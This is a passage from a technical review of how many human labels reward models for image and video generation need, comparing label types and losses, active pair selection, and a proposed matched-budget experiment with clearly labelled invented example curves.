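|---|---|
| None (original SD3) | 0.592 |
| 200 | 0.621 |
| 500 | 0.618 |
| 1,000 | 0.619 |
| Full set | 0.621 |

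Using more than 200 targets did not change this measure. The curve is already flat at the smallest number tested, so the minimum needed is unknown. Testing 10, 25, 50 and 100 targets would be more useful.

DINO similarity measures how close outputs are to the targets, not how well they agree with human judgment. The discriminator also used DINO's features, so the same network supplied both the training signal and the measurement. Two hundred targets might teach the generator the overall look of the set without covering everything people care about, and this test wouldn't detect what was missing. GAN-RM's test of different numbers of targets, which used only FID, has the same weakness.

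*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* comes closest to a matched comparison on human labels. It compares a Bradley-Terry model with a score-predicting model at different dataset sizes, using the same 2-billion-parameter backbone for both. The test set was 13,000 comparisons on prompts absent from training. Both models improved with more data, and the Bradley-Terry model performed better at every dataset size.

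That curve plots accuracy against the fraction of the dataset used, which isn't quite the same as the number of labels. The dataset has 182,000 comparisons but only 108,000 videos. If each video received one set of scores, the same fraction contains about 1.7 times as many comparisons as sets of scores, which would account for some of the Bradley-Terry model's lead. The reported accuracy is also the best validation accuracy from each run, so the same validation labels were used to help choose the model and to evaluate it.

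A preference dataset can be made smaller by using fewer prompts or fewer images per prompt. *ImageReward*'s smaller training sets have fewer prompts, whereas *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023) keeps the prompts and halves the number of images for each, which makes its reward model less accurate on both familiar and new prompts. In a text experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers a much wider range, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each prompt has 300 comparisons, so the smallest budget covers only two prompts and the largest covers 1,000. A reward model trained on 600 comparisons from 600 different prompts would probably be more accurate on new prompts, and the curve would then start higher. Reports should therefore give the number of prompts as well as the number of judgements for each curve.

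The curve for Xu and colleagues' VisionReward plots accuracy against the number of preference pairs, but it covers only the last step, fitting the checklist weights. Accuracy also rose with the number of checklist questions, and adding questions takes separate work.

### Choosing which pairs to label

A builder can also save labels by choosing pairs that improve the reward model more. The most direct evidence comes from text, where Shen and colleagues got the best results with high-information batches, and Sun and colleagues found that pairs of middle-ranked answers were often nearly useless. For images, the obvious approach is to pick pairs whose outcome is hard for the current model to predict. But a predicted probability of 50% can mean either that the model can't yet predict which image people prefer or that people are divided. A label helps much more in the first case.

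Training several scoring heads on the same labels can separate the two. Suppose five heads give a pair probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and give another pair 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 for both pairs. The expected information that a label gives about which head is right is

I = H(average p) − average of H(p),

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no outcome in bits. For the first pair, I is zero, because the heads agree that it is a toss-up. For the second, it is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits, so that pair is the better one to label.

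A practical scheme might start with 1,000 random pairs, train five heads, and then label further batches in which half the pairs have the highest I and half are random. The random half protects against mistakes that all the heads share. The first 1,000 labels count towards the budget. The test pairs have to be a random sample, because accuracy on pairs that are difficult for one model is a poor measure of accuracy on ordinary outputs.

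Pairs from a single generator are closer to the reward model's real task, yet 80% of the pairs in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* combine images from different generators. *HPSv3++* avoids this problem but could probably get more from the same annotations. When an annotator picks the best and worst of six images, the choice implies nine comparisons, because the best image beats the other five and four of those beat the worst. The dataset keeps only one of the nine. The other eight aren't independent evidence and compare images closer in quality, but trying them requires no new annotation.

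### A matched-budget experiment

Measuring a data saving properly requires holding everything constant except the kind of label and the loss. The following experiment would do that for image generators.

The pool contains 64,000 prompts with two images each, all from one generator. A single pretrained backbone computes features once for every image and its prompt, and each method trains the same small head on those features. The budgets are 250, 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 judgements.

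| Human labels | Training loss | What counts as one judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Bradley-Terry | Choosing between two images |
| The same comparisons, split into winners and losers | Binary cross-entropy | Choosing between two images |
| Pass or fail | Binary cross-entropy | Judging one image |
| The same pass or fail labels, joined into pairs | Bradley-Terry | Judging one image |
| A target set | Binary cross-entropy against generated images | Accepting or rejecting one candidate target |

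The four methods that use comparisons or pass/fail labels separate the effect of the label from the effect of the loss. SoliReward's experiments and the 12,000 text runs don't separate the two for human judgements of images. For the discriminator, every candidate target that a person inspects counts as a judgement, so if one in ten is good enough, 250 judgements yield 25 targets and 4,000 yield 400.

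The human work comes to 192,000 judgements, or about 430 hours at eight seconds each. Stopping at 16,000 judgements for each kind of label would cut this to about 110 hours and still cover the budgets that matter most to a small team. Annotators should record their time, because a pass or fail verdict may take less time than a comparison, and the methods could then rank differently when accuracy is plotted against hours.

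Several details can spoil the comparison:

- **Tuning.** Labels that help to choose a learning rate or a checkpoint are part of the budget. A model trained on 250 judgements and tuned on another 1,000 has used 1,250. Setting aside a fifth of each budget for tuning avoids this.
- **Seeds.** Five seeds for each method and budget make 125 runs, which are cheap on stored features. Each seed should shuffle the prompts and take the first 250, then the first 1,000 and so on. At 64,000 every seed uses all the labels, so the spread there reflects only the training and understates the uncertainty.
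- **The frozen backbone.** HPSv2 lost almost five points with its image encoder frozen. Repeating the smallest and largest budgets with a trainable backbone would reveal whether freezing favours one of the methods.
- **The start of the curve.** The backbone's accuracy without any human labels belongs on the plot, since it can be well above 50%.

The test set could contain 2,000 pairs from generators newer than the one in the pool. Both images in a pair would come from the same generator, and each pair would get five votes from new annotators. At 65% accuracy, the standard error would be about one percentage point. A dry run with an existing reward model in place of the annotators would expose design mistakes before anyone pays for labels.

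### Reading two curves

Suppose the experiment gave the following results for two methods. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Judgements | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 56% | 60% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Method B | 59% | 63% | 65% | 66% | 66.5% |

Method A needs 4,000 judgements to reach 64%. Method B reaches 63% with 1,000 and 65% with 4,000, so 64% is halfway between two measured points. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the budget, and halfway on a logarithmic scale is √(1,000 × 4,000) = 2,000. Method B therefore saves a factor of two at 64%. The same calculation at other levels gives:

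| Accuracy | Method A needs | Method B needs | Saving with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 350 | 2.8 times |
| 64% | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2 times |
| 66% | 10,100 | 16,000 | None; B needs 1.6 times as many |
| 67% | 16,000 | More than 64,000, if it gets there | None |

The curves cross at about 8,000 judgements, so method B is the better choice with 1,000 judgements and method A with 64,000. A paper that tested only one number of judgements could correctly report either method as better, depending on the number.

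Small errors in accuracy become large errors in the saving. Method B would need 4,000 judgements to reach 64% if its curve were one point lower everywhere, and would save nothing. If its curve were one point higher, it would need 1,000, a fourfold saving. Testing both methods on the same pairs reduces this uncertainty. A builder can estimate the uncertainty that remains by recalculating the saving for each seed and for resampled test prompts. The result should be a range, such as "between 1.3 and 3 times at 64%".

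### Whether the saving carries over to a generator

In the invented example, method A with 4,000 judgements and method B with 2,000 produce equally accurate reward models. The last step is to train two copies of the same generator with GRPO, one against each reward model, and have people compare the outputs. With two votes on each of 300 prompts, the standard error of the vote share would be a little over two percentage points. If people clearly prefer the generator trained with method A's reward model, then method B's matched it in test accuracy but was not good enough to replace it in training.

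A less accurate reward model can also train a generator that people prefer, as IsoVRM-Q2 did compared with VideoAlign. The full human study by Li and colleagues also included a generator trained with IsoVRM-VR. The IsoVRM-Q2 generator won 55.4% of its 480 comparisons, the IsoVRM-VR generator 51.2% and the VideoAlign generator 43.3%. On the automatic benchmark VBench-2.0, the IsoVRM-VR generator ranked first, with 51.5 against 49.8 for the IsoVRM-Q2 generator, so the benchmark couldn't have replaced the human comparison.

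The final check should also include a generator trained with an untuned vision-language model as the reward. In the *RationalRewards* experiments, using the 32-billion-parameter teacher directly as a judge raised FLUX.1-dev's score on an automatic test of prompt-following from 61.0 to 66.5, while the trained reward model raised it to 70.3. About 60% of the improvement therefore required no preference pairs, and only the rest should be attributed to a method's human labels.

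Automatic scores are especially risky when the experiment varies the number of machine-labelled pairs. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, a study of filling in missing parts of images, HPSv2 labelled the training pairs. As the number of pairs grew, scores from four reward models improved, but GPT-4's ratings fell markedly in the later stages. A curve based on any of those four scores would have suggested that more data was still helping.
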